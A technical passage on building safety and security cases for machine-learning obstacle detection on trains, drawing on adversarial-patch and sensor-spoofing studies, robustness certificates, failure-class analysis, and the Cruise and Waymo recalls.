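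A single attack can also defeat channels that would rarely fail together by chance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue, 2026) describes printed patches designed against several object detectors at once, so that each patch exploits weaknesses the detectors share. These patches also worked better than earlier ones on detectors that weren't used to design them. Two camera channels with differently trained networks may therefore offer little protection. A lidar measures distance, which a printed pattern doesn't change, so a second type of sensor should help more than a second network.

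### Entry points

An attacker can interfere at several points between the collection of training data and the moment the vehicle brakes. Interference at each point undermines a different claim in the safety case.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Claim it undermines | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds or relabels images | The data represent the ODD and the labels are correct | Records of where each image came from and who labelled it |
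| Objects in the scene | Alters how a person, sign or obstacle looks | The miss rate from tests holds in service | Tests with altered objects; a second type of sensor |
| Sensor signals | Disturbs or imitates what a sensor receives | The channels fail independently | Comparison between sensors and with the map |
| Communications | Sends false commands, positions or map data | Messages are genuine and up to date | Cryptographic proof of the sender's identity |
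| Software updates | Replaces or alters the program or the model | The function in service is the one that passed the tests | Digital signatures and version checks |

Engineers can protect communications and updates with established defences that don't depend on how the model works. The scene and the sensor signals are harder to protect. A radio can reject messages without a valid signature, but there is no such check for the scene in front of a camera. Manipulated training data are hard to find by testing, because the model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears.

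Rail engineers already have ways of listing attacks without assigning frequencies to them. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Virtually Coupled Train Sets* (2025) applies STRIDE to trains that run close together without a mechanical coupling. STRIDE is a Microsoft scheme with six types of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (denying a past action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Spoofing and tampering can make an obstacle detection function miss obstacles, and denial of service includes false alarms that keep stopping the train.

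### Attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition

Most published attacks on perception target models that researchers run on their own computers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four commercially available car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They presented the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

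The researchers reproduced three published designs for stickers meant to hide a traffic sign from a camera. They had no access to the cars' software, so they fitted each design to two public detectors and tested whether the stickers also worked on the cars. One car recognised both stop signs and 25 mph signs, and the others recognised one type each, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations of design, detector and pair in three drives.

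The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 set-ups and missed it every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested how well the attacks carried over to other models.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are six such moments and the attack has an independent 80% chance of working at each, it hides the sign in only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of approaches. Making a false sign appear is much easier, because one success is enough.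 With only a 20% chance at each moment, an attack succeeds in 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, of approaches.

When the researchers applied this reasoning to six public detectors, the average success rate for hiding signs fell from 39% to 13%. For one design, the success rate was 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making one appear. If a train kept every obstacle in memory until it had passed the spot, an attacker would likewise find it harder to hide a person but easier to make the train stop unnecessarily.

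Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car that failed had it and the car without it resisted every attack. The tests also took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. If all three attacks on a set-up failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

The 6.67% figure is good evidence that laboratory results exaggerate the danger to complete vehicles, but it would be a mistake to use it as a failure rate in a safety case because it is an average across different set-ups. Most of the set-ups never worked and two always did, so an attacker who knew which two worked would use only those.

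The study tested signs rather than people. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a car with a camera approached a pedestrian wearing an A4 sheet on the chest. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when the pattern was printed on it. The experiment covered only short distances and tested the detectors without the memory, lidar and braking of a complete vehicle.

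### Spoofed sensors

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor instead of altering the scene. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to stop a moving car's lidar from detecting another vehicle, and reports a success rate above 80%. The attacker had to stay within 4 m of the lidar, and the target car drove at less than 10 km/h for safety reasons. One of the two scenarios consisted of five runs of 40 m each.

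These limits matter a good deal for a train because, at 160 km/h, it would pass through the 4 m on either side of a fixed device in 0.18 seconds, enough time for about two images at ten images per second. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, also describes moving vehicles as harder targets than stationary ones, because the false signal has to follow the vehicle's motion. A device on the train itself would stay in range, so the defence depends partly on who can get to the equipment.

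A successful attack on the lidar doesn't necessarily make the vehicle miss an obstacle. *SoK* (2025), an overview of sensor attacks, traces how each one could lead to a crash. According to *SoK*, an attack that makes an object vanish from the lidar data requires that the lidar outweighs the other sensors when the vehicle combines their data, and that the interference continues without long gaps. If the vehicle brakes when either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, this attack alone can't hide one that the camera still detects. However, *SoK* lists other attacks that slow the lidar's processing. The example safety case for the regional train has only 40 m to spare, which the train covers in 0.9 seconds, so an additional delay of one second would make the claim false even if the function detected the person.

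### Tests on train perception

Few studies have tested attacks on train perception. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Two Improved Methods of Generating Adversarial Examples against Faster R-CNNs*, studied images that deceive the kind of detector trams use. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances*, tested models that find the track. They simulated rain, snow and fog, then applied two attack methods that need no knowledge of a model's internals. Recall, the share of track that the models found, fell by an average of 90% with one method and 62% with the other. These drops combine the effects of the weather and the attack, both of which were simulated only by altering images.

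No published test appears to have used a physical object to attack the obstacle detection function of a moving main-line train. Results from cars are a poor substitute because a train has to detect people from much farther away. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* ignored long distances because an attack there poses little danger to a car. With the camera assumed earlier, one pixel covers 26 cm at 1 km, so an A4 sheet is narrower than a pixel and the camera can't resolve any pattern on it. However, a very small change in brightness may be enough to hide a person at such distances.

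The safety case should include attacks on perception, because one weakness in a shared model affects every train in the fleet. Some railway engineers may object that anyone who can reach the track has simpler ways of endangering a train than fooling its camera. That is true of many attackers, and it justifies giving locked cabinets and fences priority over defences against adversarial patches.

### False stop signals in Poland

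A railway can be vulnerable to false alarms even without machine learning. Polish railway staff can halt trains remotely with a radio-stop signal. Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (26 August 2023) reported that somebody had sent such a signal on railway frequencies the night before, stopping trains in the north-west of the country. The domestic security agency investigated, and an official pointed to earlier attempts by Russia to destabilise Poland.

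More false signals followed. Officials counted nearly 100 stopped or delayed trains over the weekend (Radio Gdańsk, *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland*, 2023). On the Sunday, police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer (Reuters, *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, 2023). By 1 p.m. on Tuesday 29 August, false signals had stopped another 25 trains in four regions. Some analysts objected to calling this a cyber-attack because the perpetrators had apparently only transmitted a signal.

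In TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*, a spokesman for the infrastructure operator said that passengers had been in no danger. By the logic of a safety case he was right, because every train responded correctly to the emergency signal. Stopping is the safe state, and engineers design the system to stop trains at almost any doubt, so anyone who can create doubt can stop the traffic. If the railway allows one needless emergency stop in 10,000 operating hours, the 25 stops on that Tuesday used up four months' allowance for a fleet of 100 trains.

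Gleirscher and colleagues' freight train would have the same weakness. It brakes on a report from any one of its six camera channels, so an attacker would have to fool only one. Checking the sender of a radio signal would block most false signals, but it could also reject a genuine emergency call from a radio with an expired key. The company has to weigh these two errors against each other, as it does with misses and false alarms.

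### What a robustness certificate proves

Developers can make a model harder to fool by training it on attacked images, but someone may still find an attack they didn't include. A robustness certificate is a proof that no sufficiently small change to a particular image alters the model's answer. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines it as a radius *c* around an image *x*:

if ‖*δ*‖ < *c*, then *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*).

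Here *f* is the model, *δ* is the change to the image and ‖*δ*‖ is the size of that change. The size is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values.

One way to obtain a certified radius is to build the network so that its score can change only up to a maximum rate, called the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reports a person whenever its score is above zero, and it gives an image a score of 0.6. The certified radius is 0.6, because any smaller change to the image lowers the score by less than 0.6, so the score stays positive and the model still reports a person.

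The table compares this radius with some changes to an image of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, which the camera records in 255 steps.

| Change to the image | Size | Does the certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels changes each value by 1 step | 0.34 | Yes |
| The same sticker changes each value by 100 steps | 34 | No |
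| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 | No |
| Every value in the image changes by 1 step | 9.6 | No |
| A person 1 km away, 20 steps brighter than the ballast, disappears | 0.51 | Yes |

A visible printed sticker, a coat, a sheet of cardboard or a shadow changes the image by far more than the certified radius, so the certificate gives no guarantee against any of them. An object's apparent size, angle and lighting also change as the vehicle approaches, and each new image needs its own certificate.

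The last row shows that a radius can be too large. A person 1 km away covers about 2 by 7 pixels, and removing the person changes the image by only 0.51. A model that detects this person with a radius of 0.6 would therefore still report a person when the track was empty. A person 20 m from a city car covers more than 30,000 pixels, so the same change in brightness per pixel has a size of about 25, which leaves much more room for a useful certificate.

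A related method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the model's most common answer. It gives a certificate that holds with a stated statistical confidence. However, a commonly used noise level, a standard deviation of 0.25, equals 64 brightness steps and would obscure a distant person who differs from the background by 20.

Researchers have also developed certificates for patch attacks, in which an attacker can make any change inside a region of limited size. In one version, the model classifies narrow strips of the image separately, and each classification counts as one vote. If a patch can touch at most 20 strips, it can change at most 20 votes, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 40. This method works better for a sticker on a large sign than for a distant person, whom a small patch could cover completely.

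*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* proposes combining certificates with attacks. If a model has a certified radius of 0.6 and testers find a change of size 2 that fools it, the smallest change that fools it is between 0.6 and 2. The vehicle could also switch to a fallback whenever the radius is too small. But a certificate proves only that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model misses a person in a grey coat, it will also miss them in every image within the certified radius.

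### Cybersecurity standards

Standards for cybersecurity mostly regulate how a company finds and handles threats. They set no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

| Document | Field | Main demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Analyse threats and manage the risk throughout the vehicle's life | Published in 2021 |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Road vehicles | Run an audited cybersecurity management system as a condition of approval | Applies to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 |
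| CLC/TS 50701 | Railways | Apply the industrial security standards, IEC 62443, to rail | Technical specification from 2021, revised in 2023 |
| IEC 63452 | Railways | Protect safety and reliability from intentional attacks | Not yet published |

ISO/SAE 21434 uses attack feasibility in place of a failure rate. Analysts can rate how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires, and combine that rating with the harm the attack would do. UN Regulation No. 155 already treats security judgements as temporary. The certificate for a manufacturer's management system lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year.

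The railway specification CLC/TS 50701 divides a system into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. Alstom's *Towards the first railway cybersecurity international standard* explains that the industrial standards had not been proven in systems as mixed and spread out as a railway. IEC 63452 is to turn this work into an international standard. Benoliel (2023), presenting the project, said it would cover the whole sector, from signalling and rolling stock to fixed installations.

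The project began in May 2022, and members of IEC and CENELEC voted on a draft until 17 October 2025. Three weeks later, the draft was approved to become a CENELEC and IEC final draft. Germany held a public consultation on its version from June to August 2026. CENELEC gives 15 February 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. Until then, a company can cite CLC/TS 50701, but it is a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard.

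Zones and signatures protect equipment and messages, but they offer little help against a patterned coat, because that attack enters through the camera lens and crosses no network boundary. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, describes a more general gap. It reports that participants at another Dagstuhl seminar, in April 2024, agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 provide no clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment. Companies have therefore invented their own procedures, which differ from one another.

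### Attackers and expiry dates in the safety case

A security-informed safety case states which attackers the safety claims can withstand. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues in London developed the idea in the early 2010s, before driverless cars made it urgent. The invented entries below show how such a case could look for the regional train.

| Part of the argument | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Can reach the lineside and carry portable objects; has no access to the train, its network or the model |
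| Claim | The function still reports a standing person within five seconds |
| Evidence | Two specialists tried for 20 days to hide a dummy and failed; separate tests of each sensor |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if somebody publishes a relevant new attack or the company changes a sensor |
| Monitoring | The control centre compares disagreements between sensors by location |
| Response | Lower speed on the affected section, or a driver on the train |

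The description of the attacker limits what the company has to prove about attacks, just as the ODD limits what it has to prove about weather. An assessor can challenge that description. For instance, an attacker who has no access to the model today may have a copy next year if a supplier loses one. The company then has to check the claim again, even though nothing on the train has changed.

Twenty days of failed attacks by specialists don't give a miss rate, because the specialists weren't drawing random samples. They show roughly how much skill and time is not enough to defeat the system. That is useful evidence that it would withstand vandals, but weak evidence that it would withstand a state. The company should report how many people tried, what they knew about the model and which ideas they ran out of time to test.

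Monitoring has to cover the fleet as well as each train. A single disagreement between a camera and a lidar is probably due to a shadow or a wet lens, but three on different trains at the same bridge in one afternoon are reason to inspect the site. A runtime monitor on the train may help, but an attacker can try to fool both the monitor and the model it supervises, so detection rates measured on accidental failures don't apply to attacks.

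### Patching and re-approval

Security engineers want to repair a known weakness within days, but safety engineers want to change as little as possible because every change can invalidate earlier evidence. Participants at the April 2024 seminar named this conflict as a key challenge, and it is especially sharp for trained models. Suppose researchers publish an adversarial patch that hides people from the train's camera model. Developers might retrain the model in two weeks, but the new weights would need new test encounters, which could take five months to stage and assess. In the meantime, the railway must choose between the old model with its known weakness and a new model that nobody has assessed.

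Part of the conflict disappears if the company and the assessor agree in advance on the evidence that each type of change requires.

| Change | Evidence before release |
|---|---|
| Signature checks or network software | The model file is unchanged, its output on recorded images is identical, and the processing delay stays within its limit |
| Voter or detection threshold | New miss and false alarm rates from recorded and staged encounters |
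| Retrained model | New encounters, as for the first approval |

Designers can keep the security software separate from the perception component, so that most patches fall into the first row. These patches still need the check on delay, because the example train has less than a second to spare. For a weakness in the model itself, the quickest fix is usually to restrict operation, for example by lowering the speed where the public can easily reach the track.

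Under the common safety method for European railways, a company must decide whether a change is significant, and only significant changes require the full assessment. The criteria include novelty, complexity, how easily the company can reverse the change, and the combined effect of recent smaller changes. A company that issues a seemingly harmless patch every month therefore can't keep judging each one in isolation.

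Troubitsyna and colleagues describe dynamic safety cases as a possible improvement. Software would link each claim to its evidence and show which claims a change affects. But companies structure their safety cases differently, and some experts see a safety case mainly as a way for people to communicate rather than as a model for a computer to evaluate. The software could also show only the links that somebody had entered. If nobody recorded that the braking claim depends on the speed of the signature check, the software wouldn't flag that claim when the speed changed.

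### One case or two linked cases

Participants in the April 2024 seminar favoured a unified approach to safety and security. They observed that companies often keep the two teams apart, and that security, unlike safety, can't be built from secure parts. A secure radio and a secure braking computer can form an insecure train if the computer trusts every message the radio passes on. With a single case for safety and security, the same people would consider both when deciding, for example, whether a doubtful signal should stop the train.

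Rail standards tend to keep safety and security work separate, with a defined connection between them. iTeh's *Railway Infrastructure and Safety Standards* (2026) describes a new edition of a signalling safety standard that contains only basic cybersecurity requirements, at the interface with safety functions. Separation is practical because the security argument may change every month and the safety argument once a year, and the two need different assessors. The security argument also contains details of weaknesses that the company shouldn't send to everyone who reads the safety case.

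When safety and security have separate cases, the link between them needs as much care as either document. The safety case should list every assumption it makes about attackers, such as "only signed software runs on the train", and the security case should state who is responsible for keeping each assumption true and until when. If an assumption stops holding, the safety claim that relies on it is no longer supported.

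For communications and updates, two linked cases seem the better choice, because a safety assessor can accept the security methods as a short list of guarantees. The split makes less sense for attacks on perception. A train has to stop for a person in a patterned coat whether or not they wore it to fool the camera. The tests, sensors and remedies are largely the same for deliberate and accidental failures, so the evidence on altered objects belongs in the safety case, beside the evidence on grey coats and mist.

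## Finding the cause of a failure from a single error

A regional train was shadow running at dusk when the driver saw a person in a grey coat standing on a level crossing 250 m ahead. The driver sounded the horn and the person stepped clear. The obstacle detection function reported nothing. The company now knows that the function misses this person in this light. To make its safety case, the company also needs to know which other people the function would miss for the same reason, and how often such people will be on the track.

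The fourth problem on the Dagstuhl list concerns this step from one input to a class of inputs. A company that defines the failure class too narrowly, say as grey coats on level crossings at dusk, will fix those cases and leave related ones unfixed. If it defines the class too broadly, say as all people at dusk, the average may hide the failure, as it can when testers pool results for a whole operational design domain.

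### Replaying the miss

Engineers first have to preserve the raw data from every sensor with exact times, the model's weights, the map, the sensor calibration and the software version. An hour of raw sensor data from a car takes up several terabytes, so a vehicle can't keep everything, and an ordinary missed detection doesn't trigger it to save the recording. If there is a driver, sounding the horn can trigger the save. On a train without a driver, the recording is kept only if another channel or a runtime monitor detects a problem, or if the train hits something.

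The engineers then play the recording back through the same software. If the function misses the person again, they can start experimenting. If it detects the person, the cause may be something the replay doesn't reproduce, such as an overloaded processor that dropped images.

Next, they check the output of each stage to find where the person was lost. With the camera assumed earlier, a person 250 m away is about eight pixels wide, so the image contains something to detect. The detector may have given those pixels a low score, or it may have given them a high score in too few images, so that the tracking software discarded the detection. Or the detector may have found the person, but the model that finds the rails placed the track two metres too far to the left, so the function treated the person as a bystander. In that case the grey coat did not cause the miss, and the failure class is places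 where the model misjudges the track's position.

Burton describes a safety-related failure as a causal chain. For example, gaps in the training data leave the model with an insufficiency. A triggering condition in the input then exposes it, and the post-processing fails to compensate for the wrong output. On the level crossing, the training data might contain few people who barely stand out from the background. The model would then rely too much on contrast, and a grey coat at dusk would trigger the missed detection. Burton suggests working backwards along this chain from specific failures found in testing, but warns that poor explainability can limit the analysis.

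### Changing one condition at a time

The engineers now list conditions that may have caused the error, such as the coat, the light, the posture and the wooden surface of the crossing. They run a counterfactual test for each one, making a version of the scene that differs only in that condition and running the function on it. The results here are invented.

| Version of the scene | Result |
|---|---|
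| Original recording | Missed |
| Coat recoloured orange | Detected |
| Coat recoloured in a similar grey | Missed |
| Light raised to midday level | Detected |
| Person moved from the crossing to plain track | Missed |
| Person crouching | Missed |

The version with the similar grey is a control. If the function had detected the person in it, the editing itself would probably have changed the result. Edited images can still mislead, as other synthetic images can, so the engineers should restage the decisive versions with a dummy on a closed track.

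If a detector misses a person in a grey coat at dusk but detects them when either the coat is orange or the light is midday light, this suggests that low contrast caused the miss. "Low contrast" is a more useful description of the failure than "grey coats at dusk" because it includes a brown coat against wet ballast and excludes a grey coat against snow.

Changing one condition at a time can mislead engineers when two causes are each enough for a miss. If the person is both hard to see against the background and half hidden by a signal post, removing either problem leaves the other, and the function still misses the person. The engineers would then wrongly rule out both causes. When no single change restores detection, they have to change two conditions at once.

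### What saliency maps can establish

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image had the most influence on a model's output, usually as a coloured overlay. It can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses. Their maps highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures, which suggested that the classifier was relying on the tag. They confirmed this by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

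A saliency map can also look convincing when it contains little information about the model. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image models with random ones and redrew the maps. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, presumably because they were mostly tracing edges in the image. The maps from other methods did change, so engineers should run this test on whichever method they use.

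A missed detection is especially hard to explain with a saliency map because there is no detection to explain. Engineers have to ask which pixels raised or lowered the "person" score where the person stood. If the map highlights the edge of the person's coat, they still don't know whether the model responds to its colour, contrast or outline, or whether it would miss the next person. The map can reasonably suggest conditions to try in counterfactual tests, but it should not count as evidence in the safety case by itself.

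### Believed equivalence

Counterfactual tests cover only variations on one scene. To make a claim about other scenes, the company has to sort them into categories and assume that the function behaves similarly within each. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) calls this assumption believed equivalence, because it begins as an expert's belief and lasts only until a test contradicts it.

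Their definition uses a set of attributes, such as light and posture, each with several values. Every scene has exactly one value for each attribute. If *f* is the function and *v* is the verdict on its output, *f* demonstrates believed equivalence when, for any two test cases *x* and *y*,

if *x* and *y* have the same value for every attribute, then *v*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = *v*(*y*, *f*(*y*)).

A small set of tests for the train could look like this.

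| Test | Light | Posture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Day | Standing | Detected |
| 3 | Day | Crouching | Detected |
| 4 and 5 | Dusk | Standing | Detected |
| 6 and 7 | Dusk | Crouching | Missed |

These tests satisfy the definition even though the function misses everyone who crouches at dusk, because the definition only requires verdicts to be consistent. The person on the level crossing becomes test 8, with the values "dusk" and "standing" and the verdict "missed". This contradicts tests 4 and 5.

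Cheng and Yan allow two responses. If the function is wrong, developers change it until test 8 gives the same verdict as tests 4 and 5. If the function is working as intended, the categories were too coarse and developers refine them. They can split an existing value, such as dusk, into a lighter and a darker part, or add an attribute, such as contrast with the background. In Cheng and Yan's example, a detector misses a white lorry in heavy snow, which calls for new distinctions by snow and by vehicle colour. For a safety case, the company will usually need both responses, because a more precise category describes the danger to the person in the grey coat but does not remove it.

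Refining the categories can also reduce test coverage. Suppose there are ten attributes with four values each, and the tests cover every pair of values from different attributes. Splitting one value in two adds 36 pairs. In the worst case, the new test is the only one with one of the two resulting values. It covers only nine of that value's 36 pairs, so coverage drops from 100% to about 96%.

The method shows where a category has failed, but not that the new category is the right one. Cheng and Yan prove that adding an attribute always restores consistency if the new case has one value of that attribute and all the old cases have the other. The attribute "recorded on 12 November" would therefore restore consistency as well as "low contrast" would.

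Cheng and Yan's experiments illustrate the problem. They trained a network to keep a car in its lane, using six inputs such as the car's sideways speed. The verdict for each test case was the steering class the network chose, out of five. Whenever two cases in the same cell had different verdicts, a program cut the range of one input. After 80,000 test cases, it had divided the six inputs into 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals. That makes 11.7 million cells, of which at most 0.7% can contain a test case. New cuts became less frequent as testing went on, which Cheng and Yan attribute to most new cases agreeing with existing ones. But a case that falls into an empty cell also counts as consistent, because the cell has no earlier case for it to contradict.

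How the program divided the inputs also depended heavily on the order in which it considered them. When it tried the sideways speed first, it had divided that input into 28 intervals after 1,000 cases, but when it tried the sideways speed last, it did not divide it at all. Divisions that depend so much on the search order are poor evidence of what causes the network's behaviour.

Requiring identical verdicts is also too strict for a perception component that makes occasional errors. If the component misses 2% of people for reasons unrelated to any attribute, 50 cases in one cell have a 64% chance of containing at least one miss, so the engineers would be refining categories constantly. They need to compare miss rates between categories instead, which takes more cases.

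### Searching for weaknesses automatically

A program can look for classes of failure in existing test results before anyone has proposed a condition that might cause them. Given a description of each image, it searches for combinations of attributes with an unusually high miss rate. Engineers call the set of images that share such a combination a slice.

Sujan Sai Gannamaneni and colleagues published a search of this kind in 2025. Few image collections have labels for every attribute of interest, so the researchers use a large model trained on pictures and text to label attributes that safety experts have chosen, such as clothing or lighting. A second program then searches combinations of these attributes for weak slices. The method includes a correction for errors in the automatic labels. It has the advantage of describing each weakness in terms of the operational design domain, but it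 can't find weaknesses that depend on attributes the experts left out.

Other programs group images by similarity and describe each group afterwards. *Domino*, by Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022), tested this approach in 1,235 settings, each with a known weakness. The data included everyday photographs and medical images and signals. Domino correctly identified the weakness in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It still missed almost two-thirds of the known weaknesses, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no systematic weakness.

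Even when a model really does worse on one slice of the data than on another, the property that describes the slice may not be the cause. Gannamaneni and two colleagues tested this in 2023 with simulated street scenes in which they knew every property. Their segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a class, did worse on some pedestrian figures than on others. But when they compared scenes that were otherwise alike, the figure itself explained the difference only in some cases. In a railway dataset, the miss rate for people in grey coats might likewise be high mainly because most pictures of them come from one badly lit station.

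### Ten misses in fifty cases

To test a candidate condition, the company needs new cases, separate from the ones that suggested it. Suppose the function normally misses 2% of people, and testers stage 50 new encounters with people who barely stand out from the background. The function misses ten of them, whereas the testers would expect one miss if low contrast made no difference.

The chance of at least ten misses in 50 independent cases at a true rate of 2% is

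Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 10 to 50, ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸,

or one in 20 million. However, the engineers may have tested 20 candidate conditions in the same way and reported the worst. With more attempts, a striking result by chance becomes more likely. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies the probability by the number of attempts. Here that gives 10⁻⁶, so the evidence for a failure class remains overwhelming.

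A less extreme result shows why the correction is necessary.

| Misses in 50 cases | Chance at a 2% miss rate | After correcting for 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.000005% | 0.0001% |

Four misses would look convincing for a single condition, but among 20 harmless conditions there is a 30% chance that at least one will do that badly. An automatic search tries many more conditions. Ten attributes with four values each give 8,440 slices defined by up to three values. Ten misses in 50 would still be convincing after such a search, because the chance that at least one of 8,440 harmless slices would do that badly is only 0.04%.

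The engineers can avoid the correction for testing 20 conditions by using old recordings to choose one condition and then collecting fresh cases for that condition alone, but they still need independent cases. If they use five dummies ten times each, with the same correlation of 0.5 as in the earlier example, the 50 encounters provide only as much information as about nine independent ones. Roughly two misses in nine would occur by chance 1.3% of the time, or 26% after the correction.

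The 2% must also come from comparable scenes. If the testers staged all 50 encounters at dusk and the baseline comes mostly from daylight, the ten misses may be due to the light. A better design repeats each encounter with an orange coat at the same place and time of day.

### Repairing the function and revising the claim

Once the tests confirm the failure class, the company can estimate how much it adds to the overall miss rate. Ten misses in 50 cases give a miss rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 34%. If people with low contrast make up 3% of those on the track, the class adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and possibly a full point at the top of the interval. A function with a 1% target could therefore fail because of this class alone.

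Until the repair is ready, the company has to revise the claim in its safety case. It can exclude dusk from the operational design domain, lower the speed or put a driver on the train. Right after the miss, when the failure class is still unknown, it would be prudent to apply such a restriction to the broadest plausible class and narrow it as results arrive.

Developers might repair the function by adding low-contrast images to the training data or by adding an infrared camera. As after any retraining, they must retest it on new cases, both inside and outside the failure class. Suppose the function now detects all 50 people in a new set. If its miss rate were still 20%, this would happen only about once in 70,000 tests, so the repair clearly helped. But by the rule of three, the true miss rate in the class could still be as high as 6%, so 50 cases are too few to support a claimed miss rate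 of 1%.

### Cruise's pedestrian crash in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m.

Cruise's first public account focused on the initial collision, which it correctly said a human driver had caused, but did not explain why its car then dragged the woman. In a recall report that November, covering 950 vehicles, Cruise blamed its collision detection software, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. One camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them.

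The first explanation was too narrow, and the recall's may have been too. Changing how the car behaves after a collision would cover another crash like this one. A wider class of failure would be any situation in which the car starts moving after losing track of a person who was just in front of it. This could happen without a collision, for example when a child bends down beside the bumper to pick up a ball. A train leaving a platform could pose a similar danger to somebody who has slipped into the gap.

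Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, so there are no later data from service to show whether the repair would have been enough.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its warning signals on. Waymo's cars usually did, but in autumn 2025 some stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator.

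Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and move the car on. The feature had not caused this problem before. An engineer who looked only for errors in recognising buses would have missed this cause.

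The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of one incident. According to a later NHTSA letter, the car in that incident came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off the bus and turned left across the front of it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) calls other similar incidents highly likely, which is a sensible starting assumption when a whole fleet runs the same software.

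Waymo's engineers found their explanation in October while analysing why such events had become more common. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district then reported that violations were continuing. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents documented by the district and asked Waymo about a software fix. Waymo's recall report attributes 12 citations to the fault. The difference doesn't prove a second cause, since not every incident leads to a citation and the two counts may cover different dates.

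An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence, because every car had the new software by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district as saying the changes had not resolved the problem. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, it still named the November update as the remedy.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has since reported preliminary findings on a different kind of failure in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car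 moved off.

The prediction error described in the recall does not explain this sequence, because the car stopped correctly and moved off after a person answered its question wrongly. The question suggests that the software had not determined whether the signals were active, although the preliminary findings don't establish this. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met the school district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". The software may therefore also have trouble recognizing the bus's lights.

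Waymo's first explanation may be right for the autumn incidents, but it was too narrow to support the claim that the cars now stop for school buses. That claim covers every way a car can pass a bus illegally, including through errors in prediction, light recognition and remote assistance. A company that defined the failure class as all illegal passes would have to test all of these causes before declaring the problem solved.

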